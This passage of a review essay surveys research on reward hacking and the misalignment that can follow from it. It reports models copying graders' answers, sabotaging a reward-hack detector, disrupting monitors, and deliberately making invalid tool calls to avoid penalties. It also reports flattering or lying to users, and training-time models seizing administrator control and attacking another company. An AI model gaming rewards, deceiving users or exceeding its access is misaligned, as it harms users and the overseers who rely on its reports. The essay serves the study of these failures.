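*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared models more uniformly by giving 13 of them the same multi-step tasks, such as searching server logs or speeding up a program. Every task had an honest solution, but the workspace also contained shortcuts of a kind common in public tests. In one run, o3 found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them in two steps; the honest route took about eight. Monitoring software classified each run from its log, and its classifications matched a human check for 94% of a sample of flagged runs.

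Hacking rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In the models that showed their reasoning, 72% of the hacks included an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was efficient or that time was short.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 share an architecture and pre-training, but DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning straight from the pre-trained model, while V3's later training relied mostly on supervised fine-tuning. R1-Zero hacked in 13.9% of cases, against 0.6% for V3, and hacked more in all four families of tasks. Thaman also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models trained with more emphasis on reinforcement learning for reasoning hacked more than related models from the same company.

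This is strong evidence of an association, but it does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The two DeepSeek models went through entirely different later training, so R1-Zero might hack more because of what it learned from rewards or because it was not trained on the examples of good conduct that V3 received.

Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits, but left the shortcuts unchanged. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls on these, up from 12 on the originals.

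| Model | Hacking on standard tasks | Hacking on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose for all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's increase alone could be due to chance, but the pattern across models could not. The pattern matches what the reweighting formula predicts for training, although these models had finished training and earned no reward on the benchmark. A clean record on easy tasks is therefore poor evidence of how a model will behave on hard ones.

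### Closing the loopholes

Developers can remove many of the opportunities for reward hacking. Thaman hid the grader's files, restricted what else the agent could read, varied the intermediate data and verified each step. Hacking fell from 6.5% to 0.8% on average, while the share of tasks the models completed hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The measures worked much better together than any did alone.

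Some developers now guard their training environments against reward hacking. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes agents that were supposed to repair a program from a bug report but instead obtained the published fix. The tests passed, so the reward would have reinforced searching for leaked answers instead of repairing code. In response, the developers prepared the environments to prevent such leaks, screened them for weaknesses and audited runs throughout training. They also turned early cases of hacking into training examples meant to discourage it.

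Closing one loophole does not remove a tendency that the model has learned. Rogero reports that when Qwen's developers blocked certain ways of reaching the code-sharing site GitHub, their agents tried others. In a more serious case at OpenAI, models in training exploited an internal software system for over two months, at first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI discovered this in early July 2026, after a system crash, then patched the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models found a new way to communicate through the same system, and soon after they attacked the AI company Hugging Face over the internet, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been set.

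A developer who catches a model hacking can also penalise it, but Baker and colleagues' experiment showed that the model may then hide the behaviour instead of stopping. METR therefore suggests using detection to find and fix the flaw in the scoring program, without punishing the model for being caught.

### From cheating on tests to sabotage

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that learning to cheat on tests can lead a model to much broader misbehaviour. They taught a pre-trained model about several ways to cheat, either by training it on invented documents that described them or by describing them in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training, in environments where the cheats worked.

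The model was rewarded only for whether its code passed tests. It learned to cheat, and its behaviour then worsened on six evaluations of other kinds of misconduct, including what it said about its goals, whether it would disrupt a system that monitored it, and whether it would frame a colleague. When the researchers asked simple questions about its goals, about half of its answers involved private reasoning about hiding harmful aims. When they asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

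Standard safety training with human feedback then removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Three remedies worked better: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable. The last, called *inoculation prompting*, reduced the wider misalignment by 75–90% even though the model hacked in over 99% of its attempts.

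*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, compared two copies of a reasoning model trained on the same kind of programming tasks. One copy had a grader that missed changes to the tests, and by the end of training it cheated about 80% of the time. The other had a strict grader and almost never tried to cheat.

Neither copy gave a malicious answer to any of 44 questions about topics such as money, power and human nature. But the cheating copy was more likely than the honest one to give confident answers that it could have obtained only with tools it did not have, and to remove safety checks that conflicted with its objective. The deceptive answers became more common during training under the weak grader and less common under the strict one. This is some of the most direct evidence that the quality of an environment's feedback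 can affect honesty outside the task, in either direction. But it comes from a single pair of models, and a third test, on questions about events too recent for the models to know, showed no such increase.

### Replications on open models

Outsiders cannot repeat Anthropic's experiment exactly, because the model and its training tasks are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom reproduced its design at the UK government's AI Security Institute, using two families of open models (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). They trained the models on competition programming problems where three cheats were possible, and trained control models in the same way with the cheats disabled. They also used a stricter judge of misconduct, because the original judges had sometimes counted gibberish or confusion as malice.

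When the prompt described the cheats, all four models learned to use them, although it also told them not to. When the models had only read about the cheats in some 70,000 invented documents, the two Olmo models learned to use them and the two GPT-OSS models did not. The Olmo runs gave these results:

| Run | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
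| Olmo 7B, second | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The effect was uneven, which the averages don't show. In the first run, framing a colleague accounted for 65 of the six scores' total of 77 percentage points. The control for that model had also drifted slightly towards misconduct without any cheating, so the increase in this run was less clearly significant than for Olmo 32B. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the misalignment that followed hacking was inconsistent, although the hacking itself was consistent.

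Another team obtained a stronger contrary result in 2026 with two larger open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B. The team used reinforcement learning to train them on a wide variety of hackable coding tasks, without telling them about any of the cheats. Both learned to hack, and also hacked in some unfamiliar environments. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Yet both models scored close to zero on Anthropic's six tests, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, as it had before the training.

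Even so, those two models pursued a visible score more often than before, at least on tasks similar to the training ones. This is value drift even without malice, because the models no longer pursue quite what users ask for. But the researchers found little sign of a general drive for reward. In unfamiliar settings, the models often tried one trick and then stopped, and they missed loopholes that a model with such a drive would have found. The researchers' best guess is that training had taught the models a collection of techniques and a mild inclination to use them.

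How far hacking spreads may depend on the model family. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI fine-tuned models on some exploits and tested them on others. GPT-OSS models then used the unfamiliar exploits more often whether or not they were asked to hack, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) summarises an experiment in which GPT-4.1 became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on examples of reward hacking, even though the researchers had removed anything harmful from them. It also cites a 2026 reproduction in open models, where reinforcement learning with a language model as grader caused more misalignment than fine-tuning on the same number of examples.

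### Why the results differ

Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B can develop emergent misalignment. The team that trained them on hackable tasks also fine-tuned both on insecure code, the method that first produced emergent misalignment, and both became misaligned. The explanation for the different result on hackable tasks must involve how the models came to hack or what state they were in beforehand.

One difference is what the models had been told. Anthropic's model and the Olmo models had all received a description of the cheats, in documents or in a prompt. Kimi, GPT-OSS 120B and OpenAI's reasoning model discovered theirs by trial and error, and none of the three became broadly malicious. A description may lead a model to treat separate tricks as one kind of conduct, and to connect that conduct with other things it has read about misbehaving AI. Golechha and colleagues found direct evidence that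 the documents matter. In two of their four models, training on the documents alone raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning had taken place. (Anthropic had not seen this in its own model.)

The studies also started from different models. Anthropic used a pre-trained model that had not yet had the usual safety training, whereas Kimi and GPT-OSS had already been through their developers' full training process. In other experiments, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to give bad advice, and those without safety training became substantially more misaligned than those with it. Existing safety training may therefore stop reward hacking from spreading to other misconduct. GPT-OSS 120B fits this explanation, because it learned to hack and its misalignment score fell when Golechha and colleagues combined the documents with a prompt that described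 the cheats.

The variety of cheats might also matter. Golechha and colleagues allowed three, each of which worked on every problem, so a model could memorise them. The Kimi and GPT-OSS team used environments that required many different cheats. A model that relies on a single trick may come to behave like a cheater in general, while one that has to learn many may learn only the techniques. The team that proposed this explanation admits that it did so after seeing the results, and that too little training would produce much the same results.

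Golechha and colleagues also suspected that the KL penalty played a role. With a stronger penalty, Olmo more often reasoned as if it were solving the problem honestly and then submitted a cheat. They suggest that a model may generalise less from cheating if it does not reason about it. The penalty cannot explain the result for Kimi and GPT-OSS, which were trained without one.

Standard tests may miss some misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but when it was prompted to answer the same questions in the format of a piece of code, 25% of its answers were misaligned. A model that has learned to reward hack could similarly give no misaligned answers to standard questions but still be misaligned in settings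 that resemble its training. However, published results may overstate how often reward hacking leads to misalignment, since some researchers say that early attempts to produce misalignment this way failed and went unpublished.

No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time. A useful one would take a single model before and after safety training, teach it the same cheats with and without a description, and run the same tests on all four versions.

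### Giving permission to hack

Inoculation prompting adds a sentence or two to the training prompt and removes them before release. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives typical wordings. One asks the model to hack whenever it can, because this helps the developers find weak environments. Another says that the only goal is to make the grading program pass. For comparison, a third warns that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use such hacks.

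The usual explanation is that a model learns about itself from the behaviour that training rewards. If the prompt forbids cheating, rewarding a cheat also rewards disobedience, and the model may become more disobedient in general. When the prompt permits cheating, the same action follows instructions, so rewarding it does not reward disobedience. The tasks, tests and rewards are identical in both cases. Where inoculation works, then, the prompt rather than the environment's feedback determines how the model's wider behaviour changes, by changing whether the rewarded action counts as disobedience.

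In small models, a learned habit of reward hacking can depend heavily on the prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models were trained with a prompt that included a sentence pointing out a loophole, and they exploited the loophole almost every time. When the researchers removed that sentence, the hacking nearly disappeared.

The evidence on wider misalignment is less consistent. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six different prompts, and on two of the tests the models whose prompts permitted hacking misbehaved most, the reverse of what Anthropic had found. However, they did only one run per prompt, and their KL penalty may have weakened the effect. The team that worked with Kimi and GPT-OSS tried the opposite of inoculation, telling its models that hacking was unsafe and completely unacceptable. If rewarding disobedience were enough to cause misalignment, these models should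 have become misaligned. They hacked less for a while, then resumed, but their scores on the misalignment tests stayed the same.

Permission to reward hack also seems to work only when it is in the prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an attempt to give permission through training instead, using about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The models then trained on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests that they could pass only by cheating. The documents did not protect the models from emergent misalignment.

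Even when inoculation works, a prompt like the one used in training can later bring out misaligned behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When they later restored the prompt and asked unrelated questions, about 12% of the answers were misaligned if the model had learned from its own earlier answers, and about 22% if it had learned from another model's. In the second case, a prompt with the opposite meaning could also bring out misaligned answers. These were fine-tuning experiments, and the risk may be smaller in Anthropic's setting, because in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts, as in the first case. Developers can check for this effect by testing the finished model with prompts worded like the training prompt, including ones that forbid what it allowed.

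## Feedback from users, markets and other agents

A program that only stores the expected answers passes its tests, but a person who needs it to work will soon notice that it doesn't. People's reactions seem to be the best available check on a system's values because, unlike physical readings, they depend on what people want. Users also often react within minutes, so their feedback can keep up with frequent retraining. However, users may know little about a situation beyond what the model has told them, so their feedback can repeat the model's errors.

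### Approval, behaviour and reflection

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and a shop's AI assistant falsely says that one of the models has it. The customer rates the conversation highly, buys the television and regrets it after setting it up. The rating records what the customer approved of at the time, and the sale records what they did next, but neither records what they endorse on reflection.

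*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses an example like this to analyse the gap. At the end of the conversation, the customer can judge the advice only by its expected value, Σ b(s) U(s), where b(s) is the probability the customer gives to a possible state of the world s, and U(s) is how well things would turn out for the customer in that state. The paper scores buying nothing as 0, buying a television without the needed feature as −1, and buying the cheapest one that has it as 1. A customer who is 90% sure of the assistant's claim expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, but gets −1 if the claim is false. The assistant can therefore earn a better rating by changing b without improving the outcome.

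Ratings from real users show a similar gap. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. A classifier flagged those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or writing every message in a romantic dispute. Flagged conversations got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs, often including regret, that a user's actions had been distorted. But they stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, probably because the users hadn't noticed the mistake, so reflection couldn't correct their ratings.

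These ratings don't show how the same people would have rated different answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* by randomly assigning 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more critical one. People who talked to the flattering model rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right and 10% lower on willingness to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward flattery.

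### Retraining a coding model every five hours

Live feedback should work better for coding than for personal advice, because users often find out quickly whether code works. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on real use. The company collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then checks the new version on its own benchmarks and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data comes from the version being trained.

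In live comparisons between versions, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often. Response delays fell by 10.3%. The rate at which edits stay in the code measures what users do next, so it is harder to raise with a pleasant tone than thumbs-up ratings are.

Composer also learned to exploit the reward. The training code discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer began to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, so that it avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

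The other exploit looked more like good behaviour because it involved asking clarifying questions, which are useful when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a question instead. Nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many. The share of responses with edits would have dropped sharply if Cursor's staff had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

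Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more opportunities to hack its reward but makes hacking harder to get away with. A model that cheats on a benchmark gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and are less forgiving. They add that if the reward accurately captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model.

The argument depends mostly on that condition, and neither exploit met it. Users' complaints may have contributed to the fixes, but according to the account, monitoring caught the excess questions. Users also can't penalise a fault they haven't seen. Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a security flaw that appears months later would not affect the reward. The published gains are in useful edits and speed, and don't show whether Composer became more or less honest.

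### Hearts, thumbs and flattery

Meta tested training a chatbot on a simpler reaction, the heart that users can add to its messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which messages would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, each with a different weight on that prediction but the same weights on helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

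| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still talking. The version that said goodbye most often also received the most hearts, so real users did not stop this exploit.

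The reward model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because people rarely react warmly to them. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to counter the effect. Both versions trained to earn hearts still scored lower on safety than the baseline. This is direct evidence that training for users' approval can weaken a disposition that developers want to preserve.

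OpenAI met a similar problem on a larger scale. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and it began withdrawing the update four days later. The updated model flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced anger and other negative emotions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably amplified the shift, but OpenAI did not treat them as the only cause.

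An added reward can reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.2 lower than a candid one, while users' ratings score it 0.3 higher. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the flattering answer scores 0.1 lower overall. At 50%, it scores 0.05 higher, and training favours it. The two answers score equally at 40%, so a developer could raise the weight on ratings several times below that level without seeing a problem.

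User approval also helped the update pass its review. The new model did well on standard tests, and people in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured flattery, and OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. Live use exposed the problem within days, which partly supports Cursor's argument, but by then the update had reached ChatGPT's users. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

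### Targeting the users who are easiest to influence

Flattery is relatively easy to notice when a model treats all users alike, but it can be much harder to notice when the model targets only a few. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated such targeting in simulation by training small chat models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as a wish to use drugs, and some gave good ratings when it encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

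The reweighting formula may explain why such a small minority was enough. It applies to each prompt separately, so if a prompt reveals that a user is susceptible, the best-rated answer for that user does not depend on how many other users are susceptible. Having fewer susceptible users may slow the learning, but the model is still rewarded for the same behavior with them. Standard tests of flattery and toxicity showed no difference between the model trained with 2% susceptible users and the original model.

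In another setting, a booking assistant learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, because users could not see the error message. Williams and colleagues then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them. No real users took part, so the study shows what a model can learn from training if some people rate such behavior highly, but not how many people do.

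### Competing for simulated customers and voters

In a market, the feedback is a choice between competitors. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied how training on such choices affects two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama. Each model wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. It wrote two versions of each, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people who chose between them. The model then trained on the more popular version. In the runs below, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

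Another model, GPT-4o, checked the results for misrepresented products and for disinformation. The table compares success with deception on 1,024 new items per task.

| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
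| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article put the toll at "at least 78". Both models also used populist rhetoric more often in campaign statements and encouraged harmful behaviour more often in posts.

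The paper's headline figures make the trade-off look clearer than it was. The 188.6% increase in disinformation is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, a large increase from a low base. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. In the table, the increases in deceptive marketing amount to only three or four extra deceptive pitches in 1,024, which chance could easily produce.

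Llama's disinformation on social media fell, so success did not always require deception. El and Zou repeated the training with audiences defined by traits such as age and income instead of biographies. Populism and misrepresentation in sales also rose in these runs, but election disinformation did not change on average.

The audiences were simulated throughout training. Human participants later preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This confirms that its gain in persuasiveness carried over to people, but not that people would have rewarded the deception. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise false claims, which might reduce the effect. The simulated customers never received the product, so they could not return it or complain.

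### Waiting for the outcome

Feedback can favour honesty if people give it after they have seen the result. Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants using language models as the customers and judges. When judges rated each conversation as soon as it ended, satisfaction rose during training while the true benefit to customers fell below zero. When judges first saw whether the purchase met the customer's needs, satisfaction and true benefit both rose. In an example about televisions, the assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of the options had 8K resolution, while the assistant trained on delayed ratings correctly said that none did.

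The effect extended beyond shopping to general tests of truthfulness, where delayed feedback improved the model and immediate feedback made it worse. In a human study, participants also made better choices and were more satisfied with the assistant trained on delayed feedback.

The outcomes can be simulated, even inaccurately, as long as the assistant's statements do not influence the simulation. The assistant then cannot earn a better rating by giving the customer false hopes. But some consequences take years to appear, and some never become visible to the person affected. The users in Sharma and colleagues' data who still held false beliefs would probably have given good ratings later too. No company appears to have published a live trial in which delayed feedback made a model more honest.

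### Agents that learn from payoffs and from one another

An agent can also adapt to results and to other agents without any human reaction. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied whether rewarded departures from trained behaviour build up this way. The agents' parameters stayed fixed, but each round's decisions and rewards went into the next prompt, much like the task memories that made other agents less cautious.

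In one experiment, agents chose between solving a maths problem with a code tool, which deducted 0.7 from their score, and reasoning without it, which deducted 0.2. A correct answer to an easy problem added 1.2, so an agent that could solve it either way scored 1.0 without the tool and 0.5 with it. The researchers then gave the agents hard problems, which often required the tool. Two versions of the small Qwen model had received extra training to use it, one from preferred examples and the other by reinforcement learning.

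| Model | Tool use on hard problems, without earlier rounds | Tool use after five rounds | Accuracy without earlier rounds | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen, no extra training | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen, preferred examples | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

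Extra training raised tool use at first, but in the reinforcement-learning version, a few rounds of experience pushed it below its original level. The rewards were accurate, and skipping the tool was the right choice on easy problems, but the agents wrongly began skipping it on hard ones too. This is closer to a lost skill than to a change in values, but a habit of asking permission could disappear in the same way if it slowed the agents down on many harmless tasks.

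In another experiment, which tested imitation, eight agents repeatedly decided whether to invest in a shared pool, and each saw what the others had done. Investors gained 20% if enough agents invested and lost 20% otherwise. Han and colleagues call investing "collusion" and had trained some agents against it. When four investors were needed, 77% of untrained agents invested in the first round, compared with 57% after training on preferred examples and 36% after reinforcement learning.

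Over three rounds, investment rose when success required only two or four investors, even among the trained agents. In one group, the number of investors went from five to seven to all eight, as cautious agents cited the others' success. When success required six or eight investors, early failures usually drove investment down, often to nearly zero. The agents moved towards whatever had paid off, which did not always match their training. This shows that a trained preference can give way to imitation, but it does not show that the agents became willing to do harm, because the prompt described an ordinary investment that harmed nobody.

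Trained behaviour held up better when agents bargained in two opposing groups, for example over a city's night-time noise limit. An agent counted as breaking its role if it failed to propose a change in the direction its side wanted. Over six rounds, this became more common with GPT-4.1-mini and the untrained Qwen model, especially when one side was heavily outnumbered. Agents trained on examples of keeping to their role still rarely broke it.

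## What keeps values in place during environment training

Training on examples made the bargaining agents keep to their roles, but a task reward does nothing to preserve a habit that doesn't affect the score. Developers who want the habit to survive have to add something that pulls the model back to it. (Inoculation prompting and hardened environments instead limit what a flawed reward teaches.) Measures that pull the model back differ in their target and in who chose it.

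### Staying close to a reference model

The KL penalty pulls a model towards its reference model's behaviour, including its faults. If the reference model warns users before deleting files but also flatters them, and neither habit affects the reward, the penalty favours keeping both. The people who train the reference model therefore also choose which values the penalty preserves.

If the reference model stays the same, the penalty limits how far a model can drift over many rounds, though the model can still settle some way from its target. In the earlier file-deletion example, where warnings lowered the reward, the warnings almost disappeared within three rounds because the result of each round became the reference for the next. If the original model remains the reference, the best policy still warns 55% of the time, however many rounds follow.

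A KL penalty limits how much the model's outputs change in total, but not which outputs change. Suppose the reference model solves a task in 1% of attempts. A model that always solves it has a KL divergence from the reference of at least ln 100, or about 4.6. Dropping a warning that the reference gives 90% of the time requires a divergence of only ln 10, or about 2.3. A penalty weak enough to let the model learn the task therefore does little to stop the model from dropping the warning if that raises the reward.

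Longer training can add to the problem. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025) presents a general theory of self-improvement loops, in which a model's internal score agrees less with the real score as training optimises the internal one. The theory also allows for a penalty on changes to the model. Such a penalty slows those changes but does not correct the internal score.

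### Mixing in earlier data

A developer can also keep training the model on examples of what it should still do. Training then minimises a combination of the error on the new task and the error on the old examples. If the model starts to forget an old behaviour, the error on the old examples grows, and training pushes the model back towards that behaviour.

Robot developers already train models on web data together with robot demonstrations to preserve knowledge. The early controller RT-2 was trained this way, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026). Developers also usually freeze the part of the model that processes images, or change it only slightly, to keep what it learned from the web.

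In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the old examples contribute. They trained OpenVLA-OFT controllers to hold still instead of carrying out one prohibited task, but to keep performing the other tasks in the same set. The table gives results for two sets of simulated tasks, measured after another controller had begun the prohibited task.

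| Training examples | Prohibited task completed | Permitted tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 100% and 100% | 99.2% and 94.2% |
| Permitted tasks only | 99.7% and 100% | 98.3% and 96.7% |
| Holding still only | 0% and 0.3% | 0% and 0% |
| Both | 3.4% and 0.3% | 96.9% and 93.1% |

Without the old examples, the robot lost every permitted skill that the researchers tested. With them, it kept nearly all of its skills.

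Safety examples may protect a model only against requests in the same form as those examples. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, asked five models harmful questions about images in two ways. One version called for an answer in words, and the other called for a marked point or a box, which a robot could use as a target. Across 15,401 such pairs, the average refusal rate was 31 to 59 percentage points lower for marking, depending on the kind of harm. On questions that invited stereotypes, one model's written reasoning contained an argument for refusing 64.5% of the time, but the model still marked somebody in over 99% of those cases.

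Shayegani and colleagues then fine-tuned one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, on mixtures of refusals, harmless requests and ordinary marking tasks. When all the refusals were text replies to questions, the model's refusal rate for harmful marking requests fell from 9.7% to 1.8% on one test. When the mixture included refusals to mark, the rate rose to 96.5%, and accuracy on ordinary marking stayed at about 65%. The model also refused 24.7% of harmless requests on a separate test, compared with 15.3%.

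A developer who mixes ordinary safety conversations into robot training could therefore preserve a model's polite refusals without affecting its movements. Shayegani and colleagues tested marks on images rather than robot arms, but movements are even further from text than images are.

### Setting a limit on harm

Constrained training counts harm separately from reward. The policy maximises its expected reward while the expected total of each kind of cost stays below a limit:

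maximise E[reward] subject to E[costᵢ] ≤ bᵢ for every i

Developers choose the costs and the limits bᵢ. A common way to enforce the limits is to subtract λ × cost from the reward, where λ is a multiplier that changes during training. λ rises when the average cost exceeds its limit, which increases the penalty for harm, and falls when the average cost is below the limit.

Suppose a robot can take a quick route past a hot stove, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or a slow route with a reward of 0.7 and no cost. The limit on average cost is 0.1. While λ, the weight on cost, is below 0.3, the quick route scores higher, so the average cost exceeds the limit and λ rises. Above 0.3, the slow route scores higher and λ falls. The policy may swing between the two routes, or settle on passing the stove in one attempt out of ten. The second result meets the limit exactly, but someone standing by the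 stove could still be hurt on that one attempt.

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a controller for a simulated household robot. They wrote logical rules for five hazards, such as touching dangerous equipment or knocking over fragile objects near the target. The simulator checks each rule and counts each violation as 1. They compared the result with FLaRe, which uses reinforcement learning to improve task performance without these limits.

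| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Average cost, FLaRe | Average cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick it up | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find it and pick it up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

The combined measure of safety violations fell by 84% and success rose slightly on all three tasks, so the robot became safer without becoming less capable. But it still broke the rules often on the longest task, and constrained training does not protect against harms that no rule covers.

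Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, replace the average with a worst case. They train a second network to estimate whether the robot can still avoid harm. A robot moving fast towards a glass table may have touched nothing yet but be unable to stop in time. Formally, if ℓ(s) is a safety margin that is negative when a rule is broken, the network estimates

V(s) = max over policies of the lowest ℓ reached from state s

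with later steps counting for less. Where the estimate is safely positive, the policy learns only from the task reward, and elsewhere it learns only to recover. Across five sets of navigation and manipulation tasks, total cost was 57% lower than with SafeVLA and the success rate was 13 percentage points higher.

The safety margin comes from a vision-language model that rates each camera image, for example on how close the nearest obstacle is. Tayal and Nambi calibrate these ratings using a record of whether anything unsafe happened in each attempt. This removes the need to label every image, but the limit now depends on the vision-language model, which may miss some kinds of harm just as Robometer missed which drawer had opened. *SafeDojo* (2026) predicts safety costs inside a learned world model, which avoids dangerous practice. But if the world model fails to predict a collision, it will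 also fail to predict the safety cost.

Constrained training can also apply to what a model says. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji et al., 2025) used separate human preferences for helpfulness and safety to train a model that handles text and images. Helpfulness and safety both improved by about 34%. This training relies on people's judgements of the answers, so it doesn't penalize harms they fail to notice.

None of these methods guarantees safe behaviour after training. *VLSA* (2025) criticises constrained training for leaving a robot without an enforced boundary while it operates, and adds a layer that provides one by applying physical constraints. Such a layer can prevent a collision even if the controller's behaviour has drifted, but it does not correct the drift.

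Stopping also has to be safe. Liu and colleagues found that several controllers trained not to turn on a stove left it off when they started the task from the beginning, but turned it on in nearly every trial when they took over partway through. Others dropped the bottle they were holding. Across three sets of tasks, the group's method, which has the arm hold still, reduced completion of prohibited tasks after a takeover from 99.7% to 1.3%, with no recorded drops or falls. With a version that taught the arm to return to its resting position, modelled on HazardArena's refusal examples, the completion rate was 11.6%, and incidents occurred in 4.1% of trials. Holding still would be the wrong response for a robot with a pan over a flame, and Liu and colleagues applied their method only where a scripted test had shown that holding still was safe.

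### Writing rules from evidence of harm
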